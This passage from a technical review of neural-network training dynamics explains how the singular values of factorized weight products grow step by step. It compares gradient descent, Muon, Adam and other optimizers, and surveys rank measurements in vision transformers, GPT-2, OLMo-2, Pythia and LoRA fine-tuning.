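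The next table shows the equation's results for an inner dimension of 100. Each mode starts at s = 0, which ignores the small random initial product. The times are for the association with frequency 0.5.

| Training | τ | Time to 10 percent | Time to 50 percent | Strength of the next association at 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.001 | 0.0001 | 7.7 | 9.9 | 0.02 |
| α = 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 0.11 |
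| α = 0.1 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| W trained directly | – | 0.21 | 1.39 | 0.34 |

At α = 0.1, the factorized memory learns about twice as fast as the direct matrix, but the two associations grow in almost the same proportion. The initial plateau also disappears. Because τ depends on both w and α, a wider product needs smaller factor entries for the steps to remain visible.

Tu and colleagues also showed how this affects the recovery of a low-rank matrix from a noisy copy. In a simulation with a target of rank 5, the five largest singular values accelerated as they crossed the threshold and converged before the others. The error relative to the noiseless target was lowest in the short period before the remaining modes fitted the noise. If the initial weights are so large that every singular value stays below the threshold, training fits signal and noise at the same rate and never isolates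 the target.

Jacot and colleagues simulated linear networks at a fixed learning rate and observed shorter plateaus when the initial weights were larger. Boix-Adserà and colleagues varied the initialization scale in vision transformers.

### Many steps in a smooth curve

Data can hide the steps even when the initial weights are tiny. Suppose the inputs are whitened and the association matrix has singular values σ_k = k^(−β), with β above 1/2 so that the loss is finite. A mode activates at log(1/α)/σ_k, so by time t the memory has learned the modes with σ_k above log(1/α)/t. These are the first K modes, where

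K ≈ (t/log(1/α))^(1/β).

Each missing mode contributes σ_k²/2 to the loss. Replacing the sum over the missing modes with an integral gives

loss ≈ ½ Σ_{k>K} k^(−2β) ≈ K^(1−2β)/(2(2β − 1)).

Substituting K shows that the loss falls in proportion to t^(−(2β−1)/β). For β = 1, the loss is log(1/α)/(2t). The decay exponent (2β−1)/β is about 0.67 for β = 0.75 and 1.5 for β = 2, and it can't exceed 2 however quickly the singular values decrease.

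For β = 1 and α = 0.001, neighbouring transitions overlap from the fourth mode on, as in the earlier example of Zipf's law. Lowering α to 10⁻²⁰ would separate about twenty transitions, but most of the later steps would still be too small to notice. Learning mode 10 removes about a tenth of the remaining loss, and learning mode 100 removes about a hundredth. Learning can therefore still be stepwise when the loss curve looks smooth. The later plateaus also disappear when the singular values are equal, but in that case the steps merge into one sudden drop.

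The steps are visible only in the individual singular values. Even the stable rank is a poor guide. For β = 1 it ends at only 1.64, however many modes the memory learns, because the first mode is so much stronger than the rest. The individual singular values still distinguish factorized from direct training. With whitened inputs, a directly trained matrix contains every mode in its final proportion from the start, and its loss falls exponentially.

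Factorized and directly trained memories can produce the same power law in the loss, so a power law does not show that a memory is factorized. Suppose that tokens are one-hot with distinct answers, and that the kth most frequent token has frequency proportional to k^(−β), with β above 1. Once the memory has learned the K most frequent tokens, the loss depends on the total frequency of the rest, which is proportional to K^(1−β). A factorized memory learns tokens with frequencies above log(1/α)/t, and a directly trained one learns tokens with frequencies above about 1/t, so both losses fall like t^(−(β−1)/β). In their study of Muon, Li and colleagues proved that gradient descent on a single memory matrix cannot reduce the loss faster than this, up to logarithmic factors, under cross-entropy with some random answers.

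Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, derived the same connection between steps and power laws for a wider class of models. They started from the fact that many network layers are sums over interchangeable units, such as hidden neurons or attention heads. If the layer is smooth and each unit's gradient vanishes when its own weights are zero, then for small weights the output is, up to a constant,

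Σ_i w_iᵀ A(x) w_i.

Here w_i contains all the weights of unit i, and the matrix A(x) depends only on the architecture and the input. For a two-layer network, A(x) pairs a neuron's input and output weights, so the formula reduces to a product of two factors. For an attention head, only the value and output weights appear in this approximation. Query and key weights first appear in terms with four small factors, which agrees with the earlier finding that values grow before attention.

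When the data allow the modes to evolve independently, mode k activates at time log(1/α) divided by its growth rate. Ziyin and colleagues assume that the growth rates fall like k^(−b) and the modes' contributions to the loss like k^(−c). In the limit of many modes and small initial weights, the loss then falls like t^(−(c−1)/b). Factorized memories with whitened inputs have b = β and c = 2β, which again gives the exponent (2β − 1)/β.

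Their simulations supported both parts of the account. The quadratic formula closely matched the training of a perceptron, a convolutional network and two kinds of attention layer when the initial weights had a scale of 0.01, but visibly diverged from it at a scale of 0.2. The power law also appeared in a small nonlinear network, although Ziyin and colleagues had given that network features with power-law strengths. A standard network trained on the raw input did not follow a power law. The result therefore explains how a staircase can become a power law, but not why a language model's data would have the required structure.

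The measured curve was also slightly steeper than predicted, which Ziyin and colleagues attribute to the finite size of the initial weights. The whitened example deviates in the same way. Weaker modes have less growth to complete, so they reach half strength a little earlier than log(1/α)/σ_k, though the difference matters less as α shrinks.

### Muon removes the wait

Gradient descent stalls near a saddle because each factor's gradient is proportional to the other factor, which is tiny there. Muon, an optimizer now common in language model training, removes this dependence on size. It takes the singular value decomposition of the gradient, Σ_i g_i l_i r_iᵀ, and replaces every nonzero g_i with 1, so the update is equally strong in every direction the gradient contains. In practice, Muon applies this operation to a running average of gradients and approximates it with a few matrix multiplications,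 which leave most singular values between about 0.7 and 1.3. Theoretical analyses usually omit the averaging and take these values to be exactly 1.

For an aligned mode, gradient flow follows da/dt = b(σ − ab). Muon keeps only the sign, so both a and b grow at speed 1 until their product reaches σ. From a balanced start, the strength is

s = (α + t)²,

and it reaches its target at t = √σ − α. There is no factor of log(1/α), so making the initial weights smaller hardly delays learning. With whitened inputs and singular values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the modes finish at about 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45, so the weakest mode is complete first. In the example with one-hot tokens, every association has a final strength of 1, and all three finish together at t ≈ 1 despite their unequal frequencies.

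Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026), in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, contrasted this additive growth with the multiplicative growth under gradient descent and studied how random factors align. Their derivations are heuristic, but simulations matched the predicted rates. For a factor with a single column and a target with two singular values in the ratio r, the misalignment falls as (t/α)^(−2(1−1/r)). If the learning rate is larger than α, it replaces α in this formula.

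For r = 2, the misalignment is proportional to α/t. For r = 1.1, training a thousand times longer reduces it only by a factor of about 3.5. The singular values of the data therefore still influence which directions a narrow product learns, even though they no longer cause the directions to be learned one after another. Muon's updates also keep their size near the solution, so the weights oscillate around it unless the learning rate shrinks.

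An aligned calculation does not explain why the product of two separately updated matrices should have an even spectrum. *Uniform Spectral Growth and Convergence of Muon in LoRA-Style Matrix Factorization* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied this question in language models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a model by freezing a pretrained matrix W₀ and adding a trained product AB to it. A starts at zero and B at small random values, so AB is the entire weight change and its factors start near a saddle.

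Kang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Base to classify sentence sentiment and LLaMA-3.2-1B to follow instructions, using rank-8 products AB for the query and value matrices. With Muon, the eight singular values of AB rose almost in parallel in every layer. The effective rank, which measures how evenly the total is spread over the singular values, stayed close to 8. With AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the larger singular values often grew first, but not in every matrix.

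They then proved a corresponding result for square loss with whitened inputs. Their main theorem assumes that the inner dimension equals the rank of the target, the initial weights are small, and a slightly smoothed version of Muon trains the factors. With high probability, the square roots of all singular values that have not yet reached their targets then grow at nearly the same speed, so the one with the smallest target finishes first. In a simulation with singular values of 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 0.7, Muon learned the modes from smallest to largest, while gradient descent learned them in the reverse order.

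This is good evidence for the mechanism, because changing the optimizer removed the predicted delay in simulations with the same data, model and initialization. The LoRA experiments extend the finding to real language models, but they compare Muon with AdamW, and the theory's prediction is less definite for AdamW than for gradient descent.

### Adam and other optimizers

Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026), in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, derived the growth of an aligned mode under several optimizers. For two factors with a balanced start and whitened inputs, their equations become:

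| Optimizer | Growth of a mode, ds/dt | Wait from a small start | Order of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2s(σ − s) | Proportional to log(1/α) | Largest first |
| Sign descent and idealized Muon | 2√s until s = σ | None | Smallest finishes first |
| Simplified Adam | 2s(σ − s)/(√s(σ − s) + ε) | None if ε is far below ασ | Between the two cases above |
| Undamped K-FAC | 2(σ − s) | None | All reach half strength together |
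| Shampoo | 2s(σ − s)/d, where d grows with past gradients | Proportional to log(1/α) | Largest first at the start |

K-FAC divides the gradient by an estimate of the curvature. For an aligned mode, the curvature along each factor is s, so the division cancels the factor s that caused the delay. The mode then follows the equation for a directly trained matrix, but twice as fast. In practice, K-FAC adds a damping constant to the curvature, and the delay returns for modes weaker than that constant. Shampoo rescales the gradient by a record of earlier gradients, so it begins like gradient descent and speeds up once the record has grown.

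Simplified Adam divides each entry of the gradient by its own size plus a small constant ε. With α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, the gradient for each factor starts at 0.0005, far above the common default of ε = 10⁻⁸, so this version of Adam would have no wait. But the equation applies only if the modes coincide with individual entries of the weight matrices. Otherwise, rescaling each entry separately also mixes the modes.

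*Muon Learns Facts Better* shows that in the factual-recall task, rotating the token embeddings does not change the course of learning under gradient flow or idealized Muon. Under sign descent, a common model of Adam, one set of perpendicular embeddings led the model to learn relations and subjects at about the same time, while other sets produced a long pause between them or reversed their order. Steps under Adam are therefore harder to predict from the singular values of the data alone.

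An optimizer that learns weak modes quickly can still remove unnecessary ones. Suppose the data contain no signal for a mode (σ = 0), but the mode starts at strength s = 0.01. Under gradient descent, it follows ds/dt = −2s² and takes 450 units of time to shrink to 0.001. Idealized Muon removes it completely by t = 0.1. The time units of the two optimizers are not directly comparable, but only Muon reaches zero in a finite time. This advantage does not extend to noise in the training data, because the noise gives an unwanted mode a positive target.

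### Rare associations

Several studies have found that Muon helps models learn rare associations, but most of the theory concerns a single trained matrix. Such a memory has no saddle at zero, so these results do not show whether Muon removes the waits in a factorized memory. Instead, they show that Muon evens out the gradient of a single matrix, which otherwise weights each association by its frequency.

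Li and colleagues proved that, in their model with orthogonal embeddings, Muon reduces the loss on every association at nearly the same exponential rate. When answers are noisy and the kth association has frequency proportional to k^(−β), Muon's excess loss after T steps falls at least as fast as 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. For β = 2, gradient descent's excess loss falls no faster than about 1/√T.

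In *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) also trained one matrix directly, but with random embeddings that overlap. Suppose the embeddings are d-dimensional and the k-th most frequent association has frequency proportional to k^(−c), with c above 1. After a single step from zero, a matrix trained with Muon can recall roughly the d^(1+1/(2c)) most frequent associations, and one trained with gradient descent can recall roughly the d^(1/(2c)) most frequent. For d = 1,000 and c = 1.5, these numbers are 10,000 and 10, up to logarithmic factors.

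The advantage requires large batches, because no optimizer can learn an association that is absent from its batch. It also occurs mainly early in training. In a simplified analysis of several steps, gradient descent matched the other method's rate of progress once it had stored about d associations, and both approached the limit of roughly d².

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, combined a theorem about a single matrix with experiments on factorized ones. They trained a transformer of 160 million parameters on web text, with separate value and output matrices, and used Muon for some of the matrices and Adam for the rest. After 10,000 steps, the validation losses of the version with an ordinary feed-forward layer were:

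| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Key and query | 3.893 |
| Value and output | 3.764 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.586 |
| All of the above | 3.565 |

Muon helped most when applied to the matrices that many researchers regard as stores of facts. In a separate task with common and rare facts, both optimizers learned the common ones well, but Muon learned the rare ones better. The weight matrices trained with Muon also had more even singular values. Uniform growth in the value-output product could have contributed to these results, but Muon also evens out the singular values of a single matrix, so the experiments do not isolate the role of factorization.

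*Muon Learns Facts Better* falls between the two settings. It uses Nichani and colleagues' factual-recall model, in which the plateau comes from multiplying attention by values rather than from factorizing either matrix. Under gradient flow, the model takes about √(S/R) times as long to learn S subjects as to learn R relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the measured ratio was about 2, and under idealized Muon it was close to 1. Muon thus shortens the stage in which the model can predict only the type of answer.

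### Effects on generalization

The order that gradient descent imposes can help a model find structure shared across parts of a task. An experiment in *To Use or not to Use Muon* trained a linear network on only 14 of the 49 possible pairs of seven input domains and seven output domains. Each input domain represented the same four items by different vectors. The domains had their own input and output layers but shared a 64-by-64 matrix in the middle.

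Stochastic gradient descent also produced correct answers for unseen pairs, and the shared matrix ended with a rank of about 4, equal to the number of items. A simplified version of Muon fitted the training pairs equally well but failed on the unseen ones. Its shared matrix had a much higher effective rank, which suggests that the model had stored the pairs separately. Kang and colleagues similarly warn that uniform growth in LoRA may strengthen unnecessary directions if the product has more rank than the task requires.

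Learning the strongest pattern first is a disadvantage when that pattern is misleading. In another experiment, each training image contained a handwritten digit and a single pixel whose position also revealed the answer. On images without the pixel, stochastic gradient descent was more accurate than Muon if the pixel had been faint in training, but less accurate if it had been bright, because gradient descent then learned the pixel first.

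## Rank measurements in transformers trained on images and text

Transformers usually start from larger random weights than the theory assumes, so researchers have measured directly how rank develops during training. In these studies, "rank" can refer to the rank of the weights, of the change in the weights, or of the activations, which are the vectors a model computes from a sample of texts or images. One of these ranks can fall while another rises during the same training run.

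### Weights, weight change and activations

Suppose a 100-by-100 diagonal matrix starts with every diagonal entry equal to 1, and training enlarges the first three:

| Total added to the first three entries | Stable rank of the weights | Stable rank of the weight change |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 100 | – |
| 4, 0, 0 | 4.96 | 1 |
| 9, 4, 0 | 2.23 | 1.20 |
| 19, 14, 9 | 2.06 | 1.77 |

The initial weights are equally strong in all directions, so strengthening a few directions makes the spectrum less even. The weight change starts at zero, and its stable rank rises as the second and third directions catch up with the first. The rank of the weights can therefore fall while training adds one direction after another.

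The weight change is closer to what the theory describes, because subtracting the initial weights removes most of the random start. In a product of two matrices, however, some of the start remains. Suppose training adds one outer product to each factor of an attention head, so that W_K = K₀ + abᵀ and W_Q = Q₀ + cdᵀ. The product W_KᵀW_Q then changes by

b(Q₀ᵀa + (aᵀc)d)ᵀ + (K₀ᵀc)dᵀ,

which can have rank 2. If K₀ and Q₀ are tiny, only the rank-one term (aᵀc)bdᵀ matters. At ordinary initialization, a single new direction in each factor can therefore appear as two in the product.

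The rank of the activations also depends on the input. If the inputs to a linear layer vary in only ten directions, so do its outputs, even when the weight matrix has full rank.

The studies also use different formulas. Besides stable rank, many use the effective rank,

exp(−Σ p_i log p_i),

where p_i is the share of the i-th singular value in the total. Some compute the shares from the squared singular values instead. For a matrix with singular values 3 and 1, the effective rank is 1.75 by the first method and 1.38 by the second, and the stable rank is 1.11. Values from different studies are thus not directly comparable.

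### Vision transformers and GPT-2

Boix-Adserà and colleagues accompanied their theorem on diagonal weights with measurements of ordinary transformers. They trained vision transformers, which treat small patches of an image as tokens, and the language model GPT-2:

| Data | Model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small images in 10 or 100 classes) | Vision transformer with 6 layers, 8 heads per layer, width 512 and head dimension 128 | Adam, 500 epochs |
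| ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) | ViT-Base/16, with 12 heads per layer | Adam, 360 epochs |
| WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | GPT-2 | Adam, 3 epochs |

Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained all layers on cross-entropy from the default initialization, without weight decay or dropout. For each head, they computed the stable rank of the change in the key-query product and in the output-value product, then averaged over the heads in each layer. The average stable rank rose gradually during training and stayed low compared with that of the initial product. In GPT-2 it remained small throughout. The gradual rise was easier to see on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the rank grew less. Training the CIFAR models with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam gave a similar rise.

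For comparison, the product of two random matrices with the dimensions of the CIFAR model has rank 128 and a stable rank of about 41. With ViT-Base's width of 768 and head dimension of 64, the rank is 64 and the stable rank is about 31.

These models violate most of the theorem's assumptions, since they have full matrices and ordinary initial weights, and most runs use Adam. Their measured rank still grows gradually, but this does not establish that directions appear one at a time, because a smooth rise in an average over heads could also come from many directions growing together.

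In a second experiment, Boix-Adserà and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights in the six-layer CIFAR-10 model. They multiplied the weights of all layers by a common factor, except for the first map from image patches to vectors, which kept its usual scale. They then tracked the singular values of the weight change in a randomly chosen head of the second layer. At every scale, a few values grew well beyond the others, and the gradual growth was more pronounced when the initial weights were smaller. At the end of training, the weight changes in layers 1, 3 and 5 also had lower stable rank when the initial weights were smaller.

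The theory predicts this because a smaller starting scale delays the weak modes most, so fewer of them become active in a run of fixed length. The experiment changed the starting scale and kept the architecture, data and optimizer the same, so it is stronger evidence for the theory than the rise in rank alone.

### Early growth in feed-forward layers

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) turned gradual rank growth into a training method called *InRank*. It keeps the initial weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains only the change to it, as a product UV that starts with rank 2. During training, it compares the singular values in use with the next 100. If the variance of those 100 exceeds a tenth of the variance of all the values together, it widens U and V with small random entries.

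Zhao and colleagues applied this to the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 models trained on WikiText-103. In most of their experiments, they let the rank grow for only the first of 100 epochs and then fixed it. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, stayed close to that of ordinary training or improved:

| Model | Full rank | Average rank InRank chose | Perplexity, ordinary training | Perplexity, InRank |
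|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 254 | 19.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 286 | 20.6 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 312 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

Most of the rank growth came within the first 5 percent of training. The smooth power-law model from the previous section, in which the number of active modes grows like t^(1/β), would produce such an early rise only if the spectrum were very steep. For half of the modes to become active in that time, β would have to be about 4.3.

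However, these ranks depend partly on the algorithm's settings. When Zhao and colleagues lowered the threshold from 90 to 80 percent, the rank chosen for the small model fell from 254 to 152 and perplexity rose from 19.6 to 20.2. InRank can also add many columns at once, so its rank curve can't show whether ordinary training would add them one by one.

The accompanying theorem concerns a linear network with one hidden layer. Its formula subtracts each mode's initial strength from the logistic curve of the aligned solution, so it also describes the change in the weights from a larger initialization. But the theorem still requires an aligned initialization, and the modes rise separately only if they start far below their final strength.

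Zhao and colleagues also tracked the weight change in networks without a rank constraint. In a transformer's feed-forward layers, a few singular values dominated, but in its attention layers all of them rose above zero. They attributed the difference to the more complex nonlinearity in attention. They also found a clearer low-rank pattern in deeper recurrent networks.

Zhao and colleagues' attention result seems to conflict with that of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, but the two groups measured different things. Zhao and colleagues examined the singular values of individual weight matrices, whereas Boix-Adserà and colleagues computed the stable rank of the product of weight matrices in each head. The choice of measure also matters, because a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 511 of 0.05 has full rank but a stable rank of only 2.3.

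### Falling and rising rank during pretraining

Newer studies of language models often measure the rank of the weights themselves. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained 254-million-parameter models on about 100 billion tokens of web text, after first training some of them on formal logic or other symbolic data. In all the models, the stable rank of the attention matrices dropped sharply at the start of language training and then levelled off. Such a drop is expected when a few strong directions emerge from random weights, as in the diagonal example.

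The model may still be adding directions during the level stretch. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) explains how growing weights could cause the levelling. As the weights grow, each update becomes smaller relative to the matrix it changes, so the relative sizes of the singular values settle. The paper proves this for value, key and query matrices trained without weight decay, assuming their norms increase throughout training.

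How the stable rank changes during training also depends on the data. Cheng and colleagues found that it kept falling in both attention and feed-forward matrices during preliminary training on logic. On bracket-matching and sorting tasks, it fell only in the earliest steps.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) measures every singular value of the weight matrices in several architectures, including a transformer. The largest values grew disproportionately in every architecture. This agrees with the early drop in stable rank, but gradient descent on a single matrix can also strengthen the leading directions most.

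In a large language model, the weights of the output projection can themselves spread over more directions as training continues instead. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) follows this matrix through the training of Pythia and OLMo-2, two families of open language models with published checkpoints. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, 512 components explained nearly all the variation between tokens at steps 150 and 1,000. From step 21,000 on, even 1,024 components gave a less accurate description than a sparse dictionary, which describes each token by a few directions from a larger set. The growth was by hundreds of components between checkpoints, and it concerns only one factor of a product.

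In *Beyond Perplexity*, Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 60, 130 and 350 million parameters on web text, using ordinary training and five low-rank methods. They separately measured the rank of the weights, the updates between checkpoints and the total weight change. At 350 million parameters, ordinary training produced weights of higher rank than any low-rank method by every measure.

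Ordinary training also had the largest gap between the first and second singular values of the updates between checkpoints, relative to the first, so one direction stood out. This could result from the growth of a single mode or from persistent drift along a direction that is already strong. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether the leading direction changes from one interval to the next.

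Although GaLore projects each gradient onto a low-rank subspace, it updates a full matrix, and its total weight change had a spectrum close to that of ordinary training. ReLoRA repeatedly trains a low-rank product and merges it into the weights, while CoLA replaces each matrix with two narrow ones separated by a nonlinearity. ReLoRA ended with higher-rank weights than CoLA, but its perplexity at 350 million parameters was worse (29.99 versus 19.58). Each result comes from a single run.

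### Activations follow their own course

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied activations in OLMo-2 and Pythia models. For each checkpoint, they collected the final-layer vector of the last token in many texts and computed the effective rank from the eigenvalues of the vectors' covariance matrix. It changed in three phases:

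| Phase | Effective rank of the activations | What happens to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Warmup | Falls quickly | Output is repetitive and largely ignores the context |
| Expansion | Rises two- to threefold | Predictions follow the statistics of short phrases more closely |
| Compression | Falls again | Answers that need longer context improve |

The phases appeared in models of different sizes and in intermediate layers. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and compression late in training.

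Cheng and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in the rank of their models' activations, but the stable rank of the attention weights in the same runs dropped and then levelled off. Activations can lose rank even when no weight matrix does, for example if the model amplifies a few features that occur in every text. The three phases therefore do not test whether factorized memories gain rank in steps.

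Li and colleagues also tested how much the weaker directions matter. A Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters answered 89.6 percent of the multiple-choice science questions in SciQ correctly. Removing its ten strongest activation directions left accuracy at 89.3 percent. Keeping only those ten reduced it to 20.2 percent, and keeping only the fifty strongest reduced it to 32.7 percent. Stable rank can therefore fail to count directions that the model needs.

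In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) compared weights and activations across 108 small language models. The effective rank of the output projection varied widely, while that of the final-layer activations varied much less, and the two showed little correlation. They concluded that researchers should not use one in place of the other.

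### LoRA during supervised and reinforcement training

LoRA fine-tuning provides a cleaner test, because its trained product is the entire weight change. In *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked such products in eight Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters as the models learned to solve mathematical word problems. Each product had rank 16, and Adam trained both factors.

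This product has many directions after the first gradient step. One factor starts at zero and the other at random values, so the early product is the gradient multiplied by a random 16-dimensional projection. Its effective rank therefore need not start near one, and it often fell in the experiments.

In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates reference solutions, the effective rank fell at the lowest and highest learning rates but began to rise after about 25 steps at rates between 0.00005 and 0.0005. In reinforcement learning, where the model generates several solutions to each problem and receives a reward for correct ones, the effective rank fell at every learning rate tested.

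To find the cause, Liu and colleagues changed one ingredient at a time:

| Method | Solutions used for training | Group's average reward subtracted? | Effective rank at intermediate learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Reference solutions | No | Rises |
| Rejection sampling | The model's own correct solutions | No | Rises |
| Rejection sampling with a baseline | The model's own solutions, right and wrong | Yes | Falls |
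| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | New solutions from the current model | Yes | Falls |

Subtracting the average reward of all solutions to the same problem reversed the trend. Changing whether the model wrote the solutions itself, or whether it kept generating new ones, did not.

The theoretical model is a quadratic network whose weights include a LoRA product trained by SGD. Learning the common signal strengthens a few directions at a rate proportional to the learning rate. Gradient noise spreads the weight change over more directions, and its effect grows with the square of the learning rate. Subtracting the average cancels much of the signal that solutions to the same problem share and weakens the noise that would spread the change. The remainder is mainly the contrast between solutions, which concentrates the LoRA product on fewer directions.

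Changing the data weighting or the learning rate can therefore reverse the trend in rank, even for a product that starts at zero. However, Liu and colleagues averaged the effective rank over all the LoRA products in a model, so their curves would not show steps in individual matrices.

### Noise, learning rates and weight decay

**Gradient noise.** Each training batch gives a slightly different gradient, and the random differences add up. Suppose the change in a 512-by-512 matrix has one learned direction of strength 10, and every step adds independent noise of typical size 0.0001 to each entry. After 100,000 steps, the largest singular value of the noise is only about 1.4, but its squared singular values sum to about 262. The stable rank has therefore risen smoothly from 1 to 3.6, even though no new association has been learned.

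*From SGD to Spectra* (2025) derives equations for such noise. When the average gradient is negligible, the squared singular values move randomly and repel one another, which spreads out the spectrum. The paper reports that the equations' predictions agree quantitatively with spectra measured in transformers and vision transformers.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, separated signal from noise by comparing successive updates to all of a model's parameters. Two directions stood out from the noise in a 51-million-parameter model, and three did in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Each direction spans every weight matrix, so the number of directions doesn't indicate the rank of any individual matrix.

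The initialization sweep of Boix-Adserà and colleagues does not rule out that the weaker directions of the weight change are noise. Random changes in W_K are multiplied by W_Q in the key-query product, so smaller initial query weights reduce their contribution too. This would lower the rank of the weight change even if all its weaker directions were noise. A more direct test would be to train two copies of the model from the same initial weights on the same data in a different order. Directions that store associations should appear in both copies, while most noise directions should not.

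Batch size also affects the noise, but the evidence is mixed. Kulkarni and colleagues found that smaller batches, which have noisier gradients, gave output projections of lower effective rank, so more noise does not always mean higher rank. They attribute the lower rank to frequent tokens, which dominate small batches and push the output vectors in similar directions. However, smaller batches also require more updates for the same amount of text, and the study measured the rank of the weights, not the rank of their change during training.

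**Learning-rate schedules.** Most training runs raise the learning rate at the start and lower it later. In the gradient-flow theory, time corresponds to the sum of the learning rates of all steps so far. If the rate follows half a cosine wave from its maximum to zero, the first quarter of the steps contributes 48 percent of that sum and the last quarter contributes 2.5 percent. Rank growth can therefore level off late in training because the weights have almost stopped moving. The schedule is unlikely to explain all the early growth in InRank, since the first 5 percent of a cosine schedule contributes only about 10 percent of the sum.

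Changes in the learning rate can also produce apparent steps. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* attributes sharp transitions in the singular values of VGG, an image network, to scheduled drops in its learning rate. In Li and colleagues' work, the initial fall in activation rank coincided with the rise in learning rate. A study of rank growth should therefore plot its measurements against the accumulated learning rate, or repeat the run with a different schedule.

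Weight decay, a common form of regularization, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The weight change therefore includes the shrinkage of the initial random weights. Zhao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with a learning rate of 0.0006 and a decay of 0.1. With these values, 10,000 steps at the full learning rate shrink the initial weights by about 45 percent. In the 100-by-100 example, suppose the first entry has grown by 5 and decay has reduced each of the others by 0.45. The weight change then has a stable rank of 1.8, although training has added only one direction.

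Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained their models without weight decay, so it cannot explain their results. In a factorized memory, strong weight decay can lower the rank by preventing the model from learning weak associations. In the models of Kulkarni and colleagues, however, stronger decay kept the effective rank of the output projection higher, probably because it limited the growth of the strongest directions.

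The optimizer also affects rank. Wang and colleagues found that the effective rank of feed-forward weight matrices increased during training with Muon, whether or not the layer had a gate. Muon's even updates are enough to explain this growth.

### What a discrete step would look like

In a discrete step, one singular value of a single head's weight change would rise well above the rest while the others stayed nearly constant, and a pause would follow before the next one rose. Averaging over heads can hide this pattern. If eight heads each gain a second, equally strong direction at different times, their mean stable rank rises in eight small increments of 1/8.

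The aligned solution gives a rough estimate of how often one would need to measure. GPT-2 draws most of its initial weights with a standard deviation of about 0.02. If a direction's strength starts at the square of this value and ends at 1, its rise from 10 to 90 percent lasts from about 0.7 to 1.3 times its half-learning time. Observing the rise at five or six points would require a checkpoint every tenth of the half-learning time, or every 100 steps for a direction half-learned at step 1,000 and every 2,000 steps for one half-learned at step 20,000. Adam shortens the time before each direction is learned, so early directions could require even closer spacing.

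Even frequent checkpoints would not show separate steps if the steps overlap. From this starting strength, two modes rise one after the other only if the singular value driving the first is at least 1.8 times the one driving the second. Natural data are unlikely to have many gaps that large, so the theory predicts mostly overlapping rises at ordinary initialization.

Cheng and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, which is often enough to track directions learned late in training but not the initial drop in stable rank. They also reported stable rank for groups of layers, which would hide individual directions. *Learning to Read Out* used between 15 and 45 checkpoints per model. The closest evidence of stepwise growth comes from Boix-Adserà and colleagues, who followed individual singular values in single heads while varying the initialization. The values grew gradually and unevenly,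 most clearly from small initial weights, but the results did not establish separate jumps with pauses between them.

None of these studies matched a new direction in an attention product to the associations it stores, as Karkada and colleagues did for topics in word embeddings. A study could do this by subtracting a single mode from a head's trained product and recording which predictions get worse. If the mode stores particular associations, the loss on those associations should have fallen when the mode's singular value rose, and removing the mode should raise that loss again.
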